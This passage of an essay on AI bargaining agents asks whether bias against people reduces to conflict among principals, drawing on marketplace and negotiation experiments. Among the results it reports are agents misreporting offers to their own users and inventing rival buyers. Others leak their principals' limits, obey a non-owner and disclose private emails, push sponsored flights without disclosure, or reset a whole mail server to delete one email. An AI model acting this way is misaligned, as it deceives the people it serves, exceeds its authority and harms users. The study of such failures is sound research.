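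Shared software can move a market past the thresholds in one step. Suppose all agents claim 70 from people, and one model runs 65 percent of them. If its supplier changes the model to claim 50 from everyone, the share of agents claiming 70 falls to 35 percent. A person who claims 50 now averages 32.5, slightly more than the 30 they would get by giving way. Once people have learned to claim 50, the remaining agents have reason to claim 50 too. No single principal could have achieved this. But the supplier's customers would lose 20 per meeting until people learned to claim 50, and some might switch to a competitor in the meantime.

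The same step works in reverse. In a market where everyone claims 50, if an update made those agents claim 70 from people, a person's best claim against them would be 30. That could be the initial push that Weisbuch found necessary for a lasting convention, and it might be a side effect of training that nobody at the company intended.

The calculation behind the 42 also doesn't hold for copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) points out that a mixed equilibrium assumes the players randomise independently. Suppose Anna and Ben let their agents decide whether to commit, and the two copies always decide alike, committing 40 percent of the time. Anna and Ben then each get nothing in 40 percent of meetings and 50 in the rest, for an average of 30. If the copies worked out that they would decide alike, both could be flexible and get 50 for their principals every time. So sharing a model can help or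 hurt the people on both sides, depending on how the model reasons.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how such populations behave. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and let them allocate points to one another for ten rounds. Each agent then split ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other. Given a group label but no history, agents favoured their own group by only about 2 points. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, seeing how the groups had behaved added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label.

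Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When everyone in the invented history had split evenly, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points. When an agent's own group had favoured the other group, agents on all 15 models also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen and have no fixed loyalty to their group. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 answers, apparently because it opened every game with an even split and then conformed to that. When it was given an invented history of favouritism, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

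These results fit the argument from copies well, since a habit in one model's opening moves became the norm for a whole population. They also suggest that copies don't automatically side with one another. The size of the effect varied with the wording of the instructions, and in some smaller models one rewording eliminated it. The agents also weren't bargaining for anyone, so the experiment shows that language models can copy a group bias, but not that they would do so at a principal's expense.

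Running the same model doesn't guarantee the same outcome either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents running one model decided how much to give one another. Results differed between runs of the same model, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to sensitivity to initial conditions. Testing an agent alone before release may therefore miss a bias that develops once many copies are trading.

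### The reply that people still collect the gains

A defender of the reduction can accept all this and correctly reply that every gain still goes to some person. So, of the four readings of "reduces to", the one about gains holds. But not every loss is someone else's gain, because when a sale between two committed agents fails, both principals are poorer and nobody is richer.

The reduction fails if it is read as a claim about what people want. Some principals may welcome the bias once they learn of it, but the convention would work just as well if they all regretted it. That doesn't excuse them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Origins of Unfairness* considers the objection that O'Connor's models relieve oppressors of responsibility, and answers that members of privileged groups still choose to take advantage of unfair conventions. Anna is in that position if she knows why her agent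 gets such good prices and could afford to pay more.

The causal reading fails because the game is symmetric. If the principals had the same cars and the same wish for a good price, but people claimed 70 and agents 30, that would also be an equilibrium. Conflict between the principals exists under both conventions, so it can explain why they bargain but not why the people without agents lose. That explanation has to include the tags and what each side has learned to expect.

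The defender's best response is that people can change their tag by getting an agent. O'Connor reports a model by Popa and colleagues in which unfair conventions cannot last if members of the losing group are free to switch. For someone like Ben, then, the convention may be a temporary nuisance. But in the same research, powerful groups have an incentive to adopt new tags that set them apart, so if everyone had an agent, the market might start to distinguish expensive agents from cheap ones. And as long as some people can't or won't use an agent, the pattern continues for them even after Ben escapes it.

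The reduction fails if it requires that the principal behind a particular agent be able to stop the bias. That principal can give up her own 20 points, but she can't change what people expect from all the other agents. Since the convention is an equilibrium, O'Connor doubts that moral education or anti-bias training will do much, and recommends helping the disadvantaged to communicate and act together. She also suggests making categories easier to leave or harder to recognise. A car marketplace could make them harder to recognise by hiding whether a seller is a person or an AI agent until the two sides have agreed on a price.

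## Whether bargaining results follow the principal or the model

If AI bias against people is only a conflict between the people agents represent, differences in what the agents win should come from differences between those people. Two experiments in which agents bargained for real people can be used to test this, and their results appear at first to conflict. In one, results depended mostly on who had written the agent's instructions. In the other, agents using a better model got better prices, while telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

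### Many principals, one model

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide, but only if they agreed on a price. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and earned a bonus based on the average of what the two agents won. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions. A separate group negotiated over the same car themselves, also for bonuses that depended on the price.

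The bonus gave every participant the same goal, which was to get as much of the $4,000 as possible. In an ordinary market, one seller is in a hurry and another would rather keep the car, so their results should differ even if their agents are equally good. If the agents here had served the shared goal equally well, participants' results would have differed only because of the model's randomness.

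Results varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people did. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated AI buyers, reports that the variance was 16.5 percent higher among the 299 participants with agents than among the 304 without. About 35 percent of the deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14 percent of the deals between agents.

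Differences between the people who wrote the instructions explained 73 percent of the variation in bargaining results, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk that Imas gave about the study. Measured characteristics of the writers, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers for comparison, explained 63 percent. These figures can't be added together because they overlap, since a writer's personality affects what they write.

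Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what one wants. It doesn't always go with skill at bargaining in person. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when they sold a car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about the gender of the people instructing them, so the difference must have come through the instructions.

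Defenders of the reduction can cite these results, because the agents' winnings depended mainly on a human skill, and someone who lost to a well-instructed agent lost to the person who had instructed it. But the 73 percent describes a market in which every agent ran the same model, so the choice of model could not explain any of the differences between agents, even if the model affected them all. Nor can comparing the people who wrote the instructions explain why even splits were so much rarer among agents than among people. The model's tendencies may be responsible, or people may ask an agent to demand more than they would dare to demand themselves.

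### The same principal with a better or worse model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close to the opposite experiment. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers went into the agent's instructions, and each agent got $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

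Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same employees in each. In two, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

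For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. The average employee in the real market took part in about five deals, so the worse prices alone would cost someone with Haiku around $14.

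Differences between the employees can't explain this gap, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and each employee's instructions stayed the same across markets. A seller could lose several dollars on an item because of the model they were assigned, without being less skilled or more eager to sell.

Every extra dollar an Opus agent charged still came from one employee and went to another, so the gains went to people, as the reduction predicts. In the one possible exception, an employee told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. If an AI can own anything, the balls are a gain that went to no human, although one person authorised the purchase and another received the $3.

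Employees who got worse deals did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be chance.

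With so few people, a modest preference for Opus could have gone undetected, and a difference of a couple of dollars on household clutter is easy to overlook. But the employees could compare four sets of results side by side, whereas an ordinary customer sees only the deal their agent made and cannot know what a better agent would have got.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of Anthropic's employees asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, while others wanted them to be tough, including one who said "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item, the price received or the price paid. Sellers who wanted tough agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and those higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic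 acknowledges some tension between these results and those of Imas and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Anthropic tested a single feature of the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues measured everything that distinguished one author's text from another's. Instructions can matter a lot even if toughness doesn't help. In February 2025, people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents in a competition described by MIT Sloan, and agents that were "cold or ruthless" tended to do worse.

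The employees also had less chance to show skill at instructing an agent. They answered questions in a short interview, while participants in the car experiment wrote a full strategy, practised with it and had money at stake.

Anthropic's result for tough buyers is also imprecise. Tough buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, with a p-value of 0.778, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 78 percent of the time if toughness made no difference. These figures are compatible with anything from a saving of roughly $3 to an extra cost of roughly $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by using Opus, the better model. Toughness may therefore have helped buyers as much as Opus did, but the experiment was too small to tell.

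The studies also seem to differ on how much the model matters. In slides on the study, Imas wrote that better models made "not much of a difference". One possible reason is that a strong model can only win an advantage over a weaker one, so an upgrade cancels out when both sides get it. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when Opus agents dealt with each other, but $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer. Some of that difference may come from the items, which differed between the two groups of deals.

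Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, looked at a third source of differences, the company that makes the model. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. With the same basic instructions and the same model on both sides, buyers got on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The principals were identical, so the 30-point range came from the models.

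How patient an agent was told to be, which is the principal's choice, mattered even more. Liang and Xu varied this instruction, which need not match the principal's real patience, and it explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that their design produced. A stronger model wasn't always an advantage. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

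| Study | What stayed the same | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | Goal and model | Author of the instructions | Authors account for 73% of the variation |
| Anthropic | Person and instructions | Stronger or weaker model | Better prices with the stronger model |
| Liang and Xu | Goal and basic instructions | Maker and strength of the model, patience setting | Patience matters most, then the maker |

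Whether results follow the principal or the model therefore depends on how much each varies in a given market. If everyone in a town used the same agent, nearly all the differences in customers' results would come from the customers themselves. More of the differences would come from the models if some customers used the best one available and others used a free one.

The other side's instructions can matter too. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent asks for money that another agent holds and has been told to keep. Rewriting the appeal left the outcomes equivalent. The paper cautions that some of the differences between holders may reflect how strictly each model follows the order to keep the money. A well-written appeal may therefore fail because another principal has told an obedient agent to refuse.

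### Agents that ignore their instructions

So far the agents have at least tried to do as they were told. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how well agents follow a principal's instructions in 1,764 scenarios, such as refund disputes, hospital bills and second-hand sales. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gives each agent a simulated principal with a limit it must not exceed, private facts it must not reveal and, for some offers, a requirement to ask first. In 30 percent of the scenarios, the principal tightens the limit partway through. To pass, an agent must reach the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing private facts.

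Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their pass rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. Across all the models, 48 percent of agreements broke at least one duty to the principal. Agents revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of scenarios, depending on the model.

A leak like that can be expensive. If the car owner's agent mentioned the owner's $9,000 limit, a buyer would have no reason to offer more. Liu measured the effect with a simple rule-following agent that normally won 70 percent of the gain a faithful agent could achieve. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit, the agent's share fell to zero. The opponent in the test follows a script that exploits every leak, which Liu says real AI opponents often fail to do. Most of the models were also fairly small and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger agents would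 probably pass more often.

When an agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, a person still benefits, because the other principal gains what the first one loses. But the result doesn't reflect anything the losing principal wanted or chose. A principal who judges an agent by completed deals may not notice the problem, since the agent can close a deal and break its duties in the same message.

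One precaution is to supervise the agent during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a user while negotiating with agents that had only a written description of what the user wanted. A language model simulated the users, whose preferences were the same in both conditions. Over 11,200 runs with seven games and eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, but only 1.4 percent more in the used-car game.

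The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7 percent when the user discussed the task at the start and then stayed passive. Two principals with identical interests could therefore end up with different amounts because one had less time to contribute.

A user's presence also made misbehaviour towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly twice as common. In 14.3 percent of games, agents misbehaved towards their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. This happened even with passive users, who hadn't asked for it, and it had no relation to how much the agents earned, so it is hard to describe as one principal's advantage over another.

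Real users may affect agents differently from simulated ones. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulated and real people in hiring negotiations with an AI. The person's personality had the most influence on what happened in the simulations, but it mattered relatively little with real people, where the AI's characteristics had the strongest effects. This is a reason to be careful with Pan and colleagues' percentages, and some evidence that the model matters when a person bargains with it directly.

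### How people respond to the person behind an AI

The reduction treats an AI agent as a stand-in for its principal. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested whether people see AI agents this way. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, participants divided 100 points with another person, with an AI, or with the same AI after learning that its earnings might go to another participant.

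The first player proposes a division, which the second player can accept or answer with a counter-offer. If the first player refuses the counter-offer, they make a final offer. If the second player refuses that, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, so delay hurts the second player more.

If both players cared only about points, they could work out the result by reasoning backwards:

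1. In the final stage the first player could keep almost all 100 points. After two delays they would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the middle stage the second player would therefore have to offer 60, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
3. At the start the first player could offer just 16, and the second player would have no reason to refuse.

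An opening offer above 16 suggests that a player cares about fairness or expects the other side to reject a low offer out of anger. Participants offered more to people than to the AI. Their offers to the AI did not rise significantly when they learned that its earnings might go to a person.

Participants were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person. When the AI's earnings might benefit another participant, they were significantly more willing to accept one and reached agreement sooner.

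People do take account of the principal behind an agent, at least when they decide whether to accept, and they respond by giving way. This complicates the reduction, because the class convention described earlier holds only while more than about 71 percent of people give way. Reminders that a human being collects the money would sustain the convention if they raised that share from 70 to 75 percent. Telling unaided people that the agent's principal is a person could therefore make it easier for agents to underpay them.

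This might not happen outside the laboratory, because the beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant, and people may feel less generous towards the owners of a car dealership. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borthakur and others in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

### Better agents, worse agents and no agent

The defender advised Ben, who lost out because he bargained in person, to get his own agent. Project Deal suggests that this may not be enough. If Anna has the stronger model, she still gets better prices, even though both of them now carry the tag "AI". Ben may also be less likely to complain than before, because he has an agent and its deals look fair.

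Upgrading to a stronger model, like getting an agent in the first place, is worthwhile however many others have done it, but the advantage over others disappears once everyone has. Upgrading is still useful then because stronger models also find better deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. The strongest models also realised 98.9 percent of the possible gains, compared with 91 percent for the weakest.

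Bronevetsky's notes suggest that skill at writing instructions may matter less as companies train agents specifically for negotiation, because such agents would depend less on how the principal words a request. If that happens and the best agents remain expensive, results would depend more on what people can pay.

These experiments don't show whether, or how strongly, AI agents are biased against people who have no agent. In Project Deal every trader was an AI. In the car experiment agents bargained with agents and people with people, and Imas lists agents that interact with humans as the next phase of the research.

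Other studies give some indication of what unaided people face. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 negotiated as well as or better than business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Someone who sells a car every few years would presumably do worse. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, without conversation.

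People who bargain without an AI agent can also benefit when others use one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, where each player valued the colours differently. In one version, players could let an AI act for them. Players who acted for themselves gained 21.6 percent more in this version, because the AI proposed trades that others had reason to accept. Trades that benefit both sides are easier to find with chips than when negotiating the price of a car, where a higher price helps the seller at the buyer's expense.

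The chip experiment measured how much unaided people gained, but did not test whether an AI in their place would have got more from the same agent. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the agent, the car it is buying and the seller's replies the same, and change only whether the seller appears to be a person or an AI.

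## When an agent's objective differs from its principal's

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to get the lowest price, and the agent finds a cheap car that breaks down within a week. The agent followed its instructions, but its goal was not what the buyer wanted. This agent has a misspecified objective, meaning that its goal differs from its principal's, whether it was given that goal or developed it in training. The case for the reduction assumed that agents have no such goals. If they do, a principal's loss may benefit another user, the company that supplies the agent, or nobody.

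### Measuring how faithful an agent is

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) offer a way to measure faithfulness. They treat delegation as two games with the same moves, all of which the agents make. One game scores each outcome by the agents' objectives and the other by the principals'.

In their example, two self-driving cars each take a passenger by motorway or by a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both cars take the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The passengers value the trips differently:

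| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get trips worth 2 and 3. But the passengers' interests don't conflict, because both would get their best possible trip, worth 4 and 6, if the first car took the beach road and the second took the motorway.

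Sourbut and colleagues describe such situations with four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Payoff scales are arbitrary, so the calculation first shifts each set of payoffs until its midpoint is zero and then divides by the largest value, ignoring signs. For the outcomes in the order of the table, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3. Halving it and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment of 1/3. The second car, whose passenger also likes the motorway, scores 5/6. (This way of measuring the gap keeps the arithmetic simple. The general results need one that takes all the outcomes into account.)

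Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own objective, given what the other agents do. Both cars score 1 if they always take the motorway, even though the first is taking its passenger the wrong way.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. The cars score 1/3 and their passengers, by the same calculation, score 5/8, so the cars' preferences conflict more than the passengers' do. This makes it hard to reduce the cars' conflict to a conflict between their passengers.

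Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst result of selfish play and the best possible total that the agents can be relied on to close. Selfish cars get 6 points between them and the best possible total is 8, so cars that could be relied on for 7 would score 0.5. But cooperation between the cars would not necessarily help the passengers. The cars can reach 8 by sending either one along the beach road, but one choice gives the passengers a total of 10 and the other only 6. Because the cars' total is the same either way, maximizing it gives them no reason to choose the option that is better for the passengers.

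### How much principals can lose

The paper's Theorem 1 combines these measures into a limit on the principals' loss. With slightly simplified notation, it is

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

L is the gap between the best average payoff that the principals could have had and the one they get. The terms on the right are the possible sources of that gap:

- The first term is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and sᵢ is the size of its principal's stakes, so an unfaithful agent does more damage when its principal has more to lose. There are n principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the gap between preferences.
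- w₀ − wₑ is the loss from agents' individual mistakes. It compares the worst equilibrium of agents that play perfectly with the worst one for agents that make errors.
- (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) is the loss from poor cooperation. CC is collective capability, and w* is the best average the agents could achieve.
- r is an exchange rate that converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.
- R is a correction for agents whose objectives give some principals more weight than their stakes deserve. It disappears if one exchange rate fits all the agents, or if all the agents want the same thing and r is set suitably.

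The two cars' passengers average 2.5 when they could have averaged 5, so L is 2.5. With r set at 1, misalignment adds 2.33 to the limit, poor cooperation adds 1, mistakes add nothing and the correction adds 0.33, for a total of 3.67. The limit is loose, but it shows that misalignment is the largest risk in this case.

Principals can still lose almost everything when each agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable (Lemma 2). The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two such agents can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each principal gets 99. If only one defects, its principal gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both defect, each principal gets 1. Defecting always earns a principal one point more, so both agents defect, and each principal ends up with 98 points less than if both had cooperated. Other payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to everything. The committed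 agents discussed earlier wasted 16 percent of the pie on average, but here the bad result is the only equilibrium. Another lemma shows that this result can occur even when the two agents want almost exactly the same thing.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the limits became looser. In a further test on sampled outcomes, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging an agent's capability requires knowing what else it could have achieved.

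A class convention would not show up in L, because a 70 to 30 split and an even split both add up to 100 and so give the principals the same average. Even agents with perfect scores are only certain to reach an outcome that nobody can improve for one principal without hurting another, and a 70 to 30 split meets that condition. The theorem therefore helps answer whether people lose in total, but not whether unaided people lose to everyone else.

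The model also assumes that every principal has exactly one agent and that only agents act. It leaves out people who act without an agent, except perhaps by treating each as their own perfectly aligned agent. It also leaves out agents that answer to both a user and a supplier.

### Conflicts that no principal would endorse

Some work on conflict between advanced AI systems distinguishes endorsed from unendorsed conflict. A conflict is unendorsed if, after proper reflection, none of the people behind the systems would have approved of the decisions that led to it. The definition refers to what they would have approved of when they deployed the systems, because an AI might later distort its overseer's preferences or act when the overseer can no longer intervene.

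The claim that AI discrimination against humans reduces to conflict between the people agents represent fits best when overseers endorse every conflict their agents get into. The problem then lies in the overseers' motives, and making the agents more obedient would not help, because they are already doing what their overseers want.

Agents that sincerely try to do what their principals want can still end up in conflict that their principals don't endorse. This can happen only if the agents lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals would want in a dispute, and consulting the principals fails to prevent the conflict.

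Suppose the car owner's agent refuses an offer of $9,300 because it thinks the owner would rather keep the car than accept an unfair price. If the owner would actually take the money, the agent could save the sale by asking. Asking won't help if the agent has already made a binding commitment to hold out for more, or if it misreports the offer, as some agents did to their own users in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

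Endorsement depends on what the principals wanted, which may not benefit any of them. If Anna and Ben each approve of sending a committed agent and a sale fails, the conflict is endorsed even though it leaves both of them poorer.

### When the other side gains

Some unfaithful agents benefit the other party. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for a consumer they described to it in words. The seller's side could work out how much the consumer was willing to pay, almost dollar for dollar, from the agent's conversation alone. The agent revealed this by staying in character as the consumer.

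*When Agents Shop for You* points out that an agent told only "buy me headphones" doesn't know enough to shop well. But a description of someone who wants a reliable premium product also suggests a high budget. The agent's working objective, to speak convincingly for the customer, therefore conflicts with getting the customer a good price. Alavi and Nozari conclude that better instructions can't stop the agent from leaking information about the budget, and that the system itself has to be designed to prevent it, with some loss of personalisation.

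Agents can also obey the wrong person. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private information after someone who was not their owner described a request as urgent. A human broker who betrays a client usually expects something in return, but these agents had nothing to gain. Cheong and colleagues attribute such failures to the fact that a language model processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably verify who wrote it.

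As with the leaked limits in Liu's tests, the reduction still holds in such cases as a claim about gains. But contrary to the original objection, the gain doesn't go to the person the agent represents.

### Agents that serve their supplier

A supplier may profit when its agent neglects the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The company running the assistant earned a commission on certain airlines' tickets, and its standing instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines without requiring it to. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

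Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The company had the same incentive in every case, so these differences came from the models. But in a separate test of disclosure, Claude failed 98 percent of the time to mention that a recommendation was sponsored.

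The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off, on average to 64 percent of privileged users and 49 percent of disadvantaged ones. They inferred each user's status from a few details in the request, though the difference may look considerate because the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less.

These bookings were simulated, and the models are now about a year old, but the commercial pressure is real. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks.

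The same paper tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a short addition to the user's request, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. Users who know to add it can largely escape the bias, while others remain exposed. Similarly, in Imas and colleagues' car experiment, people who were better at writing instructions got better results.

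Steering users towards sponsors doesn't always leave them measurably worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade shoppers used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for others. Without those instructions, they described both kinds in much the same way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results for the 2,012 participants. Many more of them chose a sponsored book after a persuasive conversation than after an ordinary search, but when they could exchange their book for $1, there was no significant drop in the share who kept it. The harm is clearer when a user pays twice the price for an identical flight, because that comparison doesn't depend on taste as a choice of book does.

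#### Counting the supplier as a principal

Suppose the cheap flight costs $400, the sponsored one costs $780, and they are otherwise alike. A passenger who takes the assistant's advice loses $380. With a commission of 20 percent, the highest that Wu and colleagues tried, the assistant's company gets $156. The airlines together gain the other $224, because one receives $624 after commission and the other loses a $400 sale. Every dollar the passenger loses goes to some company and the people behind it, so the pass-through share f is 1.

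The reduction therefore holds as long as the company supplying the agent counts as a principal, because the conflict is then between the company and its customer. The case for it is even stronger here than with faithful delegates. The company wants the bias and gains from it, and its instructions, which it could remove, help cause the bias.

The reduction becomes true by definition, though, if everyone who gains from an agent counts as its principal. All gains then go to principals no matter how agents behave. A principal should be someone on whose behalf the agent acts, such as the company that writes its standing instructions, and not someone who just happens to benefit, such as a headphone seller who gains from a talkative agent.

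Agents that have two principals pose a legal problem. Under American agency law, as Cheong and colleagues describe it, an agent must act only for its principal, may not take undisclosed commissions, and can serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the agent and the user. The user can't see most of what the others have done.

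*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers. The agent works partly for the company that deployed it. Even if users get what they asked for within their budget, they miss some of the benefit the agent could have obtained for them, which agency law treats as a harm. A human agent who did this might have to give up the profits. Cheong and colleagues note that an AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose, and that the number of companies involved makes it hard to prove which one caused the harm.

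*Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an Open Markets Institute policy report by Sally Hubbard, argues that agents should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company. It treats this as a separate issue from AI alignment, which makes sense because the flight assistant can be perfectly aligned with one of its principals. If there are only two flights and the user and the company prefer different ones, an agent that fully shares the company's preference has an individual alignment of 1 with the company and 0 with the user.

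A supplier can also gain from a bias that it never asked for. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents chose between software kits for building on different companies' models. Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The bias could be deliberate or a side effect of training on the company's own documentation. If it is a side effect, the supplier gains from a bias that nobody wanted, though it could probably stop it.

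This affects the advice that Ben get his own agent. If he pays for it, as CarEdge's customers do, he knows of at least one reason it would serve him. An agent that is free because car dealers fund it through commissions might cost him more than he lost by bargaining in person.

### When part of the gain reaches nobody

Some misspecified objectives benefit no one. Suppose a company trains bargaining agents in pairs and keeps those that beat their opponents by the widest margin. The surviving agents may learn to maximize the margin instead of their own winnings. If such an agent represents the car's owner and the buyer's agent claims 70 of the 100 points, accepting the remaining 30 means losing by 40. Refusing means a tie at zero, so the agent refuses. This costs the owner $300 and the buyer $700.

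Neither principal wanted this, and the company that trained the agent gains nothing from a failed sale. The company could remove the incentive, even without knowing what other goals the agents might have picked up, by rewarding them for what they win rather than for how far ahead they finish.

Waste can also come from carelessness. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email, and a finding that the amount of computing a model uses can vary up to 30-fold between attempts at the same coding task. Some of the money spent on unnecessary computing is profit for the supplier, but the electricity is wasted.

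A bargaining agent with this kind of flaw can have a pass-through share between 0 and 1. Suppose the car buyer's agent has learned to spend a fifth of whatever it saves on further searches, which continue after the sale and are of no use to anyone. Suppose also that the computing costs the supplier as much to provide as the buyer pays for it. Then f is 0.8, and the earlier formula for how a class convention changes the total that people receive gives

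−20(1 − 0.8) = −4

The convention costs the owner $200 compared with an even split. The buyer's agent wins $700 instead of $500, and the buyer keeps $560 instead of $400, a gain of $160. Nobody receives the other $40. Conflict between the owner and the buyer therefore explains the four-fifths of the owner's loss that went to the buyer, but not the rest.

The $40 is only the waste that the convention adds, since the agent wastes $140 under the convention and would have wasted $100 after an even split. If the agent wasted $100 however much it won, the convention would add no waste, and the buyer would gain everything the owner lost.

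If the supplier instead kept the $140, f would be 1, as in the earlier case of secret skimming. The buyer would receive $560 either way and could not tell from that amount whether the missing money had gone to the supplier or been wasted. To find out, the buyer would need access to the supplier's accounts.

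## Whether models favour other models over people

Some experiments suggest that language models tend to choose text written by other models over text written by people, though none of their principals asked them to. If agents do the same in markets, people could lose out to AIs without anyone wanting that.

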